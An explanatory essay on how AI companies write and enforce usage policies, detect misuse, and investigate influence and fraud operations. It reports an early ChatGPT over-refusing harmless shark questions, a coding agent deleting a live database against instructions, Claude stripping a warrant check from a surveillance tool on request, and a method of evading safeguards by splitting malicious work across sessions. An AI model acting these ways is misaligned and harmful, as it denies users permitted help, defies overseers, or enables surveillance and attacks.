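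Anthropic has loosened one of its election rules. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new texts and found that a ban on personalised vote or campaign targeting had been removed. The remaining rules mostly cover deception, intimidation and disruption, such as automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin. OpenAI still bans political campaigning and lobbying, which is easier to enforce because a reviewer can recognise a campaign leaflet. Anthropic allows honest campaigning, so its reviewers have to judge whether a leaflet is deceptive, often without seeing how it is used.

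Rijo also noticed that Anthropic may now restrict or end a customer's access if it suspects a violation, whereas under the 2025 text it could do so if it learned of one. The company has also added two milder responses, warning users and limiting their access. The new wording probably describes enforcement more accurately, because a classifier produces a probability and the company seldom sees the harm itself. It also gives customers less protection against mistaken suspicion.

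The requirements for high-risk uses are the part of Anthropic's policy least like a platform's rules, and they allow these uses only under certain conditions. Under the current text, a business that uses Claude to advise or decide about people in eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment, must have a qualified person review the recommendation and must tell the person affected that AI was involved. One exception lets an insurer pay a claim in full on Claude's recommendation without human review, where the law allows it, but an offer to pay part of the claim still needs a reviewer. Rijo reports that Anthropic has removed articles generated for publication from the high-risk list.

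Six more categories cover machinery. If Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, and no person approves each action, a qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. These requirements are closer to safety engineering, such as the brake on a lift, than to anything in Facebook's rulebook.

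The addition that drew the most comment was a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", which is in the same section as the rules on harassment and on promoting suicide. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reported that Anthropic intends the ban for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. It does not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or model testing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) linked the rule to Anthropic's inquiry into whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* made fun of the idea.

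The rule is hard to apply. Reviewers can measure how long the abuse lasted, but "needless" is a value judgment of the kind that Willner tried to remove from Facebook's rules in 2009. A bully and a novelist might also type the same sentences. Errors are less serious because the likely penalty is light. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reported that the main response will remain Claude's ability to end the conversation, and noted that the wording does not mention bans. However, the policy's general terms allow Anthropic to suspend an account over any suspected violation, so a ban remains formally possible.

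### How Anthropic tests its rules

Anthropic's Safeguards team uses a "Unified Harm Framework" to think about what its policy should cover. In its 2025 account of the team's work, Anthropic lists five kinds of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. Staff consider how likely a misuse is and how many people it would affect. For example, one fake review does trivial economic harm, but a service that produces a million of them could make reviews useless to everyone.

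The framework can help staff notice harms they might have overlooked, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is not a grading system. It doesn't specify how much psychological harm outweighs a given loss of autonomy, so two careful people could use it and draft different rules.

In Policy Vulnerability Testing, outside experts in subjects such as terrorism, child safety and mental health identify their concerns. Anthropic then gives Claude difficult prompts on those subjects and checks the answers against its usage policy. The results go to the people who write the rules, train the model and build the detection systems.

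Platforms had a much harder time testing a rule before using it than AI companies do. Willner compared drafting one to astrology, because the author had to guess how thousands of reviewers would react to the words, and retraining them took too long to try several versions. With a model, a company can change the wording and see the effect at once. Still, a bad answer in one of Anthropic's tests could mean either that the rule has a gap or that Claude is failing to follow a sound rule. Anthropic's example, the 2024 election banner, was a change to the product, not the policy.

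### Is sorting harder than choosing values?

Most public argument about moderation concerns values, such as how much nudity or political abuse a company should allow. Willner thinks this is largely the wrong argument, because platforms are bad at classification, the job of sorting material into the categories their rules describe, and bad sorting undermines any set of values. People ask why bad things happen on Facebook if Mark Zuckerberg is good and in control of it, much as theologians ask why God permits suffering, and they conclude that Zuckerberg must be greedy or indifferent. Willner answers that platforms have far less control than this reasoning assumes.

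Reclaimed slurs are a good example. Many people would agree that members of a group may use a slur among themselves that outsiders may not. To apply that rule, a reviewer has to know whether the speaker belongs to the group and whom they are addressing, and a single post may reveal neither.

Willner's most striking evidence is that Facebook's twelve experienced sorters reached only 40 per cent agreement when sorting images of child sexual abuse, which nobody disputed were unacceptable. Willner did not say how many categories there were, or whether the figure meant that all twelve agreed on 40 per cent of the images or that any two of them agreed 40 per cent of the time. In the first case, individual sorters could have been fairly consistent: if each independently chose the most common answer 93 per cent of the time, all twelve would agree on about 42 per cent of the images. In the second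 case, they were much less consistent. Either way, Facebook could not rely on one reviewer's decision matching another's, which is enough to support the argument that experience and shared values don't produce consistency.

Willner's claim is better understood as describing what limited moderation at the time than as implying that values matter less. OpenAI bans political campaigning and Anthropic does not. Anthropic forbids erotic chats, while OpenAI's usage policy contains no general ban on sexual content for adults. Perfect sorting would not resolve either disagreement. Willner predicted in the talk that people would fight more about what the rules should be as companies got better at applying them.

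### Does training inherit the reviewers' errors?

Willner argues that training a model involves the same problem moderators have, because it also requires sorting good responses from bad. Companies commonly improve a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning, which makes responses that score well more likely. In one version people score the responses, and in another a second AI model does.

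Developers connect the two tasks. Klyman quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, which describes tests for whether the model refuses harmless requests because it mistakes them for breaches of the usage policy.

Willner's main example is the early ChatGPT that wouldn't give facts about sharks. It shows that a trained model can misapply a rule, but not that disagreement among raters was the cause. Even if every rater had marked graphic violence as bad, the model could still have applied the rule to sharks if too few training examples showed what didn't count as violence. This explanation is closer to what happened with the photographs of people kissing.

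A company can average out much of the random disagreement among raters over borderline answers by collecting enough judgments, but collecting more won't remove a mistake that all the raters share. For example, if they all treat any mention of blood as violent, the model will learn to do the same.

Feedback from an AI model changes the balance between these errors. GPT-4's decisions closely matched Willner's own, which suggests that a model can be far more consistent than a group of employees. A consistent model also repeats its mistakes, but Willner still prefers this because a company can study and correct a fixed set of biases. On Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety teams, people stayed about nine months on average, so the biases kept changing with the staff.

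The claim is therefore only partly right. Training can inherit a badly drawn rule or a shared misunderstanding, but not necessarily the level of disagreement that Willner found at Facebook. Willner's evidence about people and GPT-4 comes from sorting content, so a direct test would have to measure how consistently people and models judge responses during training.

### Rules for users and rules for models

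A usage policy sets out what users may do. AI companies also write documents about how their models should behave, which platforms had little need for because people wrote the posts. Klyman notes, for example, that many developers train their models to be polite but don't forbid users from generating rude content.

OpenAI's main document on how its models should behave is the Model Spec. An earlier version, reproduced in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, describes the usage policies as a complement that covers how people should use the products. Either can be violated without the other. Somebody who asked ChatGPT about sharks broke no rule, and the fault lay with the model. Somebody who has ChatGPT write a flattering hotel review and posts it under a false name breaks the usage policies, even though the model may have had no reason to refuse. OpenAI can retrain the model in the first case and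 close the account in the second.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need judgment for situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance and added a passage on using earlier conversations and other context to work out what people want.

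In 2009, Facebook moved from gut feeling to detailed rules because it could no longer count on its reviewers to share the same instincts. OpenAI is moving in the opposite direction, in the hope that a single model trained on the reasons for its rules can apply broad values more reliably than those reviewers could.

OpenAI still sets firm boundaries and uses a chain of command to decide which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. The company explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of the social good, it would be settling moral questions for everyone.

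Values need examples just as rules do, and the most useful examples are borderline cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one overall, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Facebook's reviewers in India would have recognised the problem.

### Should a policy only permit or forbid?

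A former member of Meta's generative AI safety team argues in *Speed-Running Content Moderation* that social media companies spent fifteen years on the wrong question, whether a post should stay up or come down. A chatbot is still composing its response, so the useful question is what it should say. The essay argues that AI companies repeat the old mistake when they block forbidden requests. They should use what users type to understand their situations and spend most of their effort on training good judgment. The essay endorses a colleague's proposal to check whether a response falls within the range that qualified experts would consider reasonable.

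The essay's argument is persuasive about conversations, because a person who mentions self-harm may need a careful answer that neither "permitted" nor "forbidden" describes. Its history is less convincing, since platforms also attached labels and reduced how widely posts spread, and the essay itself describes stricter standards for posts that a platform recommends. The essay comes from Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots using standards that experts help to write, so its author has a professional interest in the remedy it proposes.

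In *From Alignment to Access Control*, IBM researcher Baracaldo (2026) classifies policies by how precisely they are defined and how firmly a system can enforce them. Software can enforce a list of forbidden words every time, but a classifier will enforce a vaguer rule such as "Prevent hateful speech" imperfectly. The worst mismatch arises when a company has a precise rule and merely asks the model to follow it, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database after being clearly told to change nothing. Good judgment would have helped, but withholding permission to delete would have been much safer.

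Baracaldo thinks some rules cannot be made precise. Nobody has an exact definition of flattery, for example, so a company that wants less of it has to accept imperfect enforcement. Judgment is therefore the better guide for most of what a model says, while hard limits are better for actions that a company must reliably prevent.

A model can give a partial or tactful answer, but a company enforcing its rules against a user must at some point decide whether to close the account. The user needs to know beforehand what could lead to losing access, and needs a definite rule to dispute if the company gets it wrong. A standard like "experts would have found this unreasonable" is too vague to meet either need.

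## How is misuse found and answered once a model is in use?

Some users will break the rules however well a company writes them and trains its model, so AI companies also monitor use. Anthropic's detection systems have to process trillions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. That is too much for people to read, so software sorts it first and staff review a small part of what remains.

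### One conversation through Anthropic's checks

Suppose someone asks Claude for thirty versions of a text message saying that a parcel is waiting and a small fee is due. The messages could be for a delivery company's customers or for a scam to collect card numbers.

Classifiers check conversations as they happen. Anthropic builds them from Claude models, either by writing instructions for the model or by training a special version, and can run several at once, each to detect a different harm. If one flags possible spam, software can add instructions to the system prompt, the background text that guides Claude's behavior. Anthropic calls this response steering. Claude might then ask which company is sending the messages. In a narrow set of cases, the software prevents Claude from answering at all.

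A company can check the model's answers as well as users' requests. According to *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, most teams let the user see the answer while the check is still running, assuming that most answers are fine. This makes the service faster, but someone misusing the model may read part of a forbidden answer before the software withdraws it.

Steering barely affects an honest customer, so Anthropic can do it on weak evidence. Closing an account needs stronger evidence, which a single conversation rarely provides. The same user might return the next day for a payment page in the colours of the national post office, and the day after that for a program that texts a long list of numbers. Each request looks like ordinary web work. To connect them, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and a second pass checks the summaries for problems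 with the account as a whole. Anthropic applies this method to possible hacking and to the tool that lets Claude operate a computer.

Real offenders do split up their work. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes someone in Iran who used free accounts to build malware and fake login pages aimed at other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the job into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

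Anthropic combines automated detection with human review. Its staff investigate patterns of violations before deciding whether to warn a user or, in severe cases, close the account. A banned user can appeal. Anthropic's published description of the process doesn't specify which of these decisions a person must approve.

A separate tool, meant to protect privacy, sorts conversations into broad topics. It helps Anthropic estimate how common a harm is without following individual users. When customers use Claude through another company's platform, Anthropic works with that company to monitor violations and act on them.

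### The arithmetic of rare abuse

Even a very accurate classifier will be wrong about most of the conversations it flags if the abuse it looks for is rare enough. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

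The classifier flags 95 of the 100 harmful conversations. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, or about 10,000. Only about 0.94 per cent of the roughly 10,095 flags are therefore correct. If a company banned people based on a flag alone, it would ban them over about 105 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

Catching more of the abuse hardly raises the share of flags that are right. Even if the classifier found all 100 harmful conversations, that share would be about 1 per cent. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, the classifier would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and nearly 9 per cent of its flags would be right, which is still far too few for automatic bans.

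False flags are a good reason to base penalties on patterns rather than single flags. At the original error rate, a harmless user who has fifty conversations has about a 1 in 20 chance of at least one false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of three or more is about 1 in 50,000.

But the errors often aren't independent. A nurse who asks about overdoses will ask again, and the classifier will probably make the same mistake. The AI Dungeon player with an eight-year-old laptop would have set off the filter every time the laptop came up. Counting flags helps rule out random errors but not mistakes the classifier repeats, so somebody has to read the conversations to find out what the user was doing.

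One reviewer would need 42 eight-hour days to read 10,095 flags at two minutes each. Human review is therefore practical only if companies reserve it for serious decisions and let software handle the mild ones, such as steering a response.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic reported in February 2025 that it had banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. The count fell to 690,000 in Anthropic's August 2025 update and rose to 1.45 million in its January 2026 update. In July 2026, Anthropic reported 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of the year.

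| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The latest total works out to about 63,000 bans a day. People could hardly have studied each one, so software presumably made most of the decisions, and the human review Anthropic describes covered only a minority.

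The total is also a poor measure of misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic's page listed only breaches of the usage policy as grounds for a ban. Since January 2026 it has also listed breaches of the terms of service and of the policy on supported countries, so the 11.4 million could include people who used Claude harmlessly from an unsupported country. Anthropic gives no breakdown, so the nearly eightfold rise could reflect more abuse, more users, better detection or a campaign against accounts in unsupported countries.

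The appeals figures are more worrying, because the share of appeals that succeeded more than doubled from 3 or 4 per cent while the number of bans was rising steeply. Anthropic's detection may have become less careful as it expanded, or its reviewers may have become more generous. Either way, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, and the number of mistaken bans is probably higher, because only about 3.5 people appealed for every 100 banned. Some of those who didn't appeal were guilty, and some will have opened a new account or moved to another chatbot instead.

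### Images of child abuse

Anthropic checks images uploaded to its own products against the signatures of known child sexual abuse images, a method called hash matching that social networks also use. An ordinary photograph will almost never match, so even one match is strong evidence that the upload is known abuse material.

Finding new images still requires a classifier, which produces false positives. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic described using only hash matching and reported 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). For the second half, it described using classifiers as well and reported 5,005 pieces. Some of the increase may therefore be abuse that Anthropic would have missed with hash matching alone.

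On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier for child sexual abuse images, together with new warnings in ChatGPT, advice for developers and support for police investigators, as described in its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. NCMEC helped to train and evaluate the classifier, which gives each image a score for a human reviewer to consider and estimates whether the image is AI-generated. Investigators need to know this because a real photograph may mean that a child needs rescuing. In a statement that OpenAI published with its child safety plans, NCMEC said that generative AI is making this crime easier to commit and increasing its scale.

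Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. It also reports that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first result, because finding the same abuse with 52 per cent of the flags makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be right. Neither figure shows how often the flags are right. The rate could have doubled from 1 per cent or from 40 per cent, and a reviewer's job would be very different in each case. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) attributes the comparison to tests with partners, which would make it somewhat more independent.

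Partners ran their own tests. At fal, which hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed that 72 per cent of the classifier's high-confidence flags were new abuse material. At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Neither figure measures how much abuse the classifier missed, because both cover only flags that reviewers examined. In a test by SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, the classifier detected 90 per cent of drawings and animations that sexualise children.

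OpenAI provides the classifier free, but only to organisations it approves. They must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop* (2026). This condition is sensible because a small forum that used the classifier without a reviewer would either delete innocent pictures or accumulate illegal ones that nobody reported. ROOST makes free safety software, and its program Coop lets small organisations review and report images.

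When someone asks ChatGPT for such material, it interrupts with a warning that explains the consequences and points the person towards specialist help. OpenAI then removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, though the help stays available. Repeated attempts can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a report to the authorities. OpenAI took advice on this from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, partly by counselling people worried about their own behaviour.

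For child safety, Anthropic also uses warnings, changes to the prompt and account restrictions before bans, which it keeps for severe or repeated abuse. OpenAI has been more specific about its response to a first attempt, which is a temporary pause. The pause will sometimes affect a harmless user, such as a teacher who phrased a question about abuse badly, but it ends the next day. Cases where users threaten violence are harder, because the company must decide whether to call the police.

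### What a private conversation hides

Social networks learned to detect abuse mainly from how accounts behaved, because people had evaded word filters by misspelling slurs, putting text inside pictures and changing their code words every week. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* explains that a misinformation classifier might barely look at what a post claimed and rely instead on how fast and in what pattern accounts reshared it. People spreading false claims could easily reword a post, but it was much harder for them to make a thousand fake accounts share it the way real people would.

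Tracking reshares and mapping followers don't work on a conversation between one person and a chatbot, which has neither. The AI company has to go back to examining the words, a method that worked badly for social media platforms. Language models have made that method work better. For example, a classifier built on Claude can recognize a misspelled slur.

AI companies also lack complaints from victims. On Facebook, the target of a threat could report it, but the target of a fraudulent email doesn't know that Claude wrote it, and the person who asked for it has no reason to complain. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) does list user reports alongside automated detection for the services that European law covers. Presumably most of these reports are about bad answers, because only the user sees the conversation.

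Anthropic's investigators also examine how accounts behave, looking for spikes in activity compared with typical use and for accounts that seem to belong together. In two of the Chinese surveillance cases in the September report, Anthropic found that the users had connected through the same commercial VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from. In another Chinese case, the user had Claude turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials. Anthropic took the steady volume as a sign of bureaucratic work.

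AI companies may also see a propagandist's instructions and rejected drafts, while social media platforms such as Facebook usually saw only the finished post. The user who produced those briefings told Claude to play a senior analyst of public opinion working for the Chinese government, a detail that an investigator at a social network could have spent months trying to uncover.

### From a first lead to a ban

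Investigators handle organised misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides their work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Leads come from detection software, the enforcement team, partners in the field and public sources. After a ban, investigators share what they learned with the people who maintain classifiers and write policies, and sometimes with governments or the public.

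An OpenAI case from August 2026 illustrates these steps. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), it began with some AI-generated posts on social media. The accounts behind them promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community in Israel and published an index that praised Russia's sovereignty and criticized Western countries'. The users wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and told it to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian.

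The investigators then examined the institute's website, which ChatGPT had not written. They checked 36 articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. One, by three migration researchers, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. One of the researchers was Kate Hooper, and the professor is Kate Howell. Another article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance of parties the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so the phrase probably came from a machine translation.

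From this evidence, OpenAI judged that the accounts very likely originated in Russia, but it named no organisation. It also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine whether they knew about the Russians. OpenAI banned the accounts and published its findings.

Linking accounts to each other is usually easier than finding out who their owners work for. In the case of the briefings, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a government contractor. Skill used to be a clue to who was behind an attack, because only well-funded groups could run complicated ones. Anthropic's investigators no longer rely on it, since a lone criminal with an AI model can now do work that once took a skilled team.

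### The false fronts

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published by OpenAI on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign that each hid behind seemingly independent people or institutions.

The Russ
ian operators used an invented woman called Mia Clark to run the Social Research Center, a research organisation in Latin America that claimed to study the Indian diaspora. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local researchers hired by the centre produced much of what it published, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia, partly with forged leaks and scripts for fake audio recordings.

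They mostly used ChatGPT, though, to write reports to their superiors. In one, they described impersonating an education authority in Peru and asking schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

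That reaction earned the campaign OpenAI's highest rating so far. OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before joining the company. It has six categories, based on how far a campaign's material travels:

- In Category 1 it stays within one community on one platform.
- In Category 2 it either spreads further on that platform or appears on several platforms without spreading.
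- In Category 3 it spreads among real users on several platforms.
- In Category 4 the mainstream media pick it up.
- In Category 5 a celebrity, politician or other prominent figure amplifies it.
- In Category 6 it prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the Russian campaign in Category 5, the first time it had given that rating to an operation it disrupted. The Burke Institute had reached the lower end of Category 3. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, scored above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

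The 5 records the furthest point the campaign's material reached, and one politician's remark is enough to raise the rating. It doesn't measure whether the material changed anyone's mind about Ukraine. The account of what happened also relies on the operators' own claim that they wrote to the schools, and OpenAI warns that they took credit for other events they had nothing to do with. The news reports confirm that something happened at a school but not who caused it.

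The rating is even weaker evidence of how much AI contributed. In most cases OpenAI did not see the Russians using its models to make campaign material. The Iranians relied on ChatGPT much more, but their campaign got a lower score. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4. It rated a separate effort to post batches of comments Category 2 because hardly anyone responded to them.

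Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago the Iranians would have struggled to write English good enough for real outlets to publish. Linvill thought the Russian underlings had used AI to save themselves work, and that this had helped get them caught.

OpenAI did not name the outlets, but reporters identified some of them. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors in the Middle East Monitor, a British site that has since removed their author pages. Posts by another remain in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can publish. OpenAI can ban the people who wrote an article with ChatGPT but cannot take the article down, whereas Facebook could delete the Russian posts of 2016 along with the accounts.

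### A criminal case

Fraud investigations use much the same methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes case studies of romance scams and influence operations. The largest criminal case in Anthropic's September report concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless the companies pay.

One of them, a French speaker who used the name frkoo, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and had software search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Working keys arrived in a chat group, sorted by type, and most of the break-ins linked to frkoo began with them. Frkoo also ran a shop for stolen payment cards at a web address that imitated the French national police's. The shop included customers' details and a map of their home addresses.

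Other affiliates went after larger targets. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens over about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. One affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the extorted companies for reporting security flaws to them.

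The attackers also stole keys to AI services. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Stolen keys make the account signals that AI companies depend on less reliable, because the account belongs to the company whose key was stolen. That company has done nothing wrong, may have a long and respectable history, and will lose its service if the AI company closes the account.

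Anthropic banned the people it found and shared what it learned with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. It linked the affiliates by comparing their methods and aims, since each seemed to use their own tools. Frkoo had also carelessly left server addresses and passwords exposed.

### Beyond the published cases

The operators in these cases were often careless, which should affect how people interpret the cases. The Russians in Latin America gave OpenAI a written account of their work by using its model to write their memos. Had they written the memos by hand, investigators would have had much less to find. OpenAI has exposed 30 influence operations in two and a half years, and no one, including OpenAI, knows how many it missed.

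Anthropic says it picked its cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical misuse. A broader sample gives a more ordinary picture of cyber misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and that about two thirds had used AI to make hacking tools such as malware. Like the picked cases, this sample includes only people Anthropic caught.

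The effect of the bans is harder to establish. OpenAI concluded in its first report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), that its services had not significantly enlarged the operations' audiences. OpenAI wrote the rules, found the offenders, chose the cases and judged the results. Reporters can look up a published article, as NBC did, but outsiders can't inspect the conversations or check whether the offender stopped.

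Some offenders return after being caught. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign it called Stop News, apparently run by a marketing company. A year later, *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the same people were back on ChatGPT and were making videos with other companies' AI tools. They had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for those tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of offenders who use several models. When one company bans such a group, its own figures will show the misuse ending even if the group carries on with other companies' tools.

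Companies can reduce this problem by sharing information. Anthropic told other companies when the people behind weapons projects in the September report had also used their services. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which technology companies exchange signals about child abuse offenders. Neither arrangement covers models that people run on their own computers.

Mali's state intelligence service has a surveillance platform that a single Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in the capital, built for it using Claude. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part that compiles a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the subscriber from using Claude for further design work. The ban did not affect the platform, because it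 runs on local models.

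## How does trust and safety differ from safety engineering and information security?

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety as keeping a system from harming the world around it, and security as keeping the world, often an adversary in it, from harming the system. Trust and safety deals with a third kind of harm, which one person does to another through the system.

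Most of the other differences follow from that one. The table lists each profession's usual practices, though many teams depart from them.

| | Safety engineering | Information security | Trust and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Faults, poor design, unexpected conditions | Adversaries who defeat a control | People who use a service to hurt others |
| What it protects | Life, property, the environment | Systems and data | Users and anyone they can reach |
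| Unit of analysis | The hazard | The vulnerability | The user and their behaviour |
| Measure of success | Risk below an agreed limit | Attacks stopped or caught quickly | Less abuse |
| Tolerated error | A stated probability of failure | Ideally none in a critical control | Some abuse missed, some users wrongly punished |
| Disclosure | Shares the causes of accidents | Holds back a flaw until there is a fix | Publishes totals and chosen cases, hides detection methods |
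| Attitude to the user | Someone who will make mistakes | Someone who must prove who they are | A customer who may be a victim or an offender |

### Hazards, vulnerabilities and people

Safety engineers start from a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm. They judge the risk by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. If the risk is more than they will tolerate, they add something to reduce it, such as a brake that closes when a lift loses power. To design that brake, they need to know how much the passengers might weigh, but not who they are.

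Security staff look for vulnerabilities, weaknesses that an adversary can exploit. They commonly aim to protect three properties: confidentiality (secret data stays secret), integrity (nobody alters data or software without permission) and availability (the service keeps running). An intruder who reads someone's email breaches confidentiality even if the owner never finds out.

A trust and safety investigator often can't judge a message without knowing something about the people involved. "I know which school your daughter goes to" is reassuring from a new childminder and frightening from a stranger the recipient has blocked twice. The app delivered both messages correctly, so the investigator has to look at the history between the two accounts.

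The harm also tends to come sooner. Stamos and colleagues observe that a security failure often hurts people only after the attacker takes several more steps, whereas a threat hurts the recipient when they read it. They describe a grid that Facebook once used to prioritise abuses by the harm to the victim and the product's share of responsibility. Terrorism does great harm but would exist without Facebook, while criminals who extort money by threatening to publish intimate pictures may depend almost entirely on the product. A safety engineer would recognise the first measure as severity, but the second is needed because other people use the service for their own ends.

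Stamos came to believe that abuse causes far more harm online than security failures do, and he drew this as a pyramid. Abuse fills the base, and all of information security fits into the top. The tip, a single pixel, represents attacks that use previously unknown software flaws. The pyramid is based on one experienced practitioner's judgment rather than measured data. The tiny share it gives to attacks on unknown flaws may also be going out of date, since OpenAI's models found and exploited such a flaw during a test the company disclosed in July 2026.

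### How much failure each profession accepts

Many accidents happen at fairly steady rates, so engineers can estimate how often they will happen. Attackers, however, look for a rare failure and cause it on purpose. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a failure with a one-in-a-million chance of happening by accident may happen every time once an attacker controls the conditions that cause it.

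Safety engineers work largely with probabilities, while security staff prepare for the worst case. Suppose a certain odd phrase makes a chatbot reveal another customer's data. If ordinary users type it once in a million requests, a service that handles 5 million requests a day will average five leaks a day. But somebody who learns the phrase can cause a leak with every request. Security researchers therefore tend to consider a defence broken once anyone has found a reliable way around it.

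Trust and safety resembles both information security and safety engineering. Spammers change their wording when a filter catches them, just as attackers adapt to security measures. But there are enough spammers to count, as there are with failures in safety engineering, and nobody expects the count to reach zero. A team that halves the fraud on a marketplace has done well, while a security measure that stops only half of attackers is a bad one.

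The professions also treat false alarms differently. A lift's brake closes in every power cut, even when the passengers are in no danger, and people accept being stuck for an hour because a fall would be much worse. In a security team, a false alarm usually wastes an analyst's time. In trust and safety, a customer can lose their account because of one, so the team can't block everything that looks suspicious.

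Safety engineering is less settled for AI than for lifts and aircraft. In established industries, safety engineers can set a target, such as the probability that a protective device will fail when needed, and design a system to meet it. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that nobody could yet quantify the failures of AI models in this way, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Engineers who can't estimate a risk can't show that it is below the limit.

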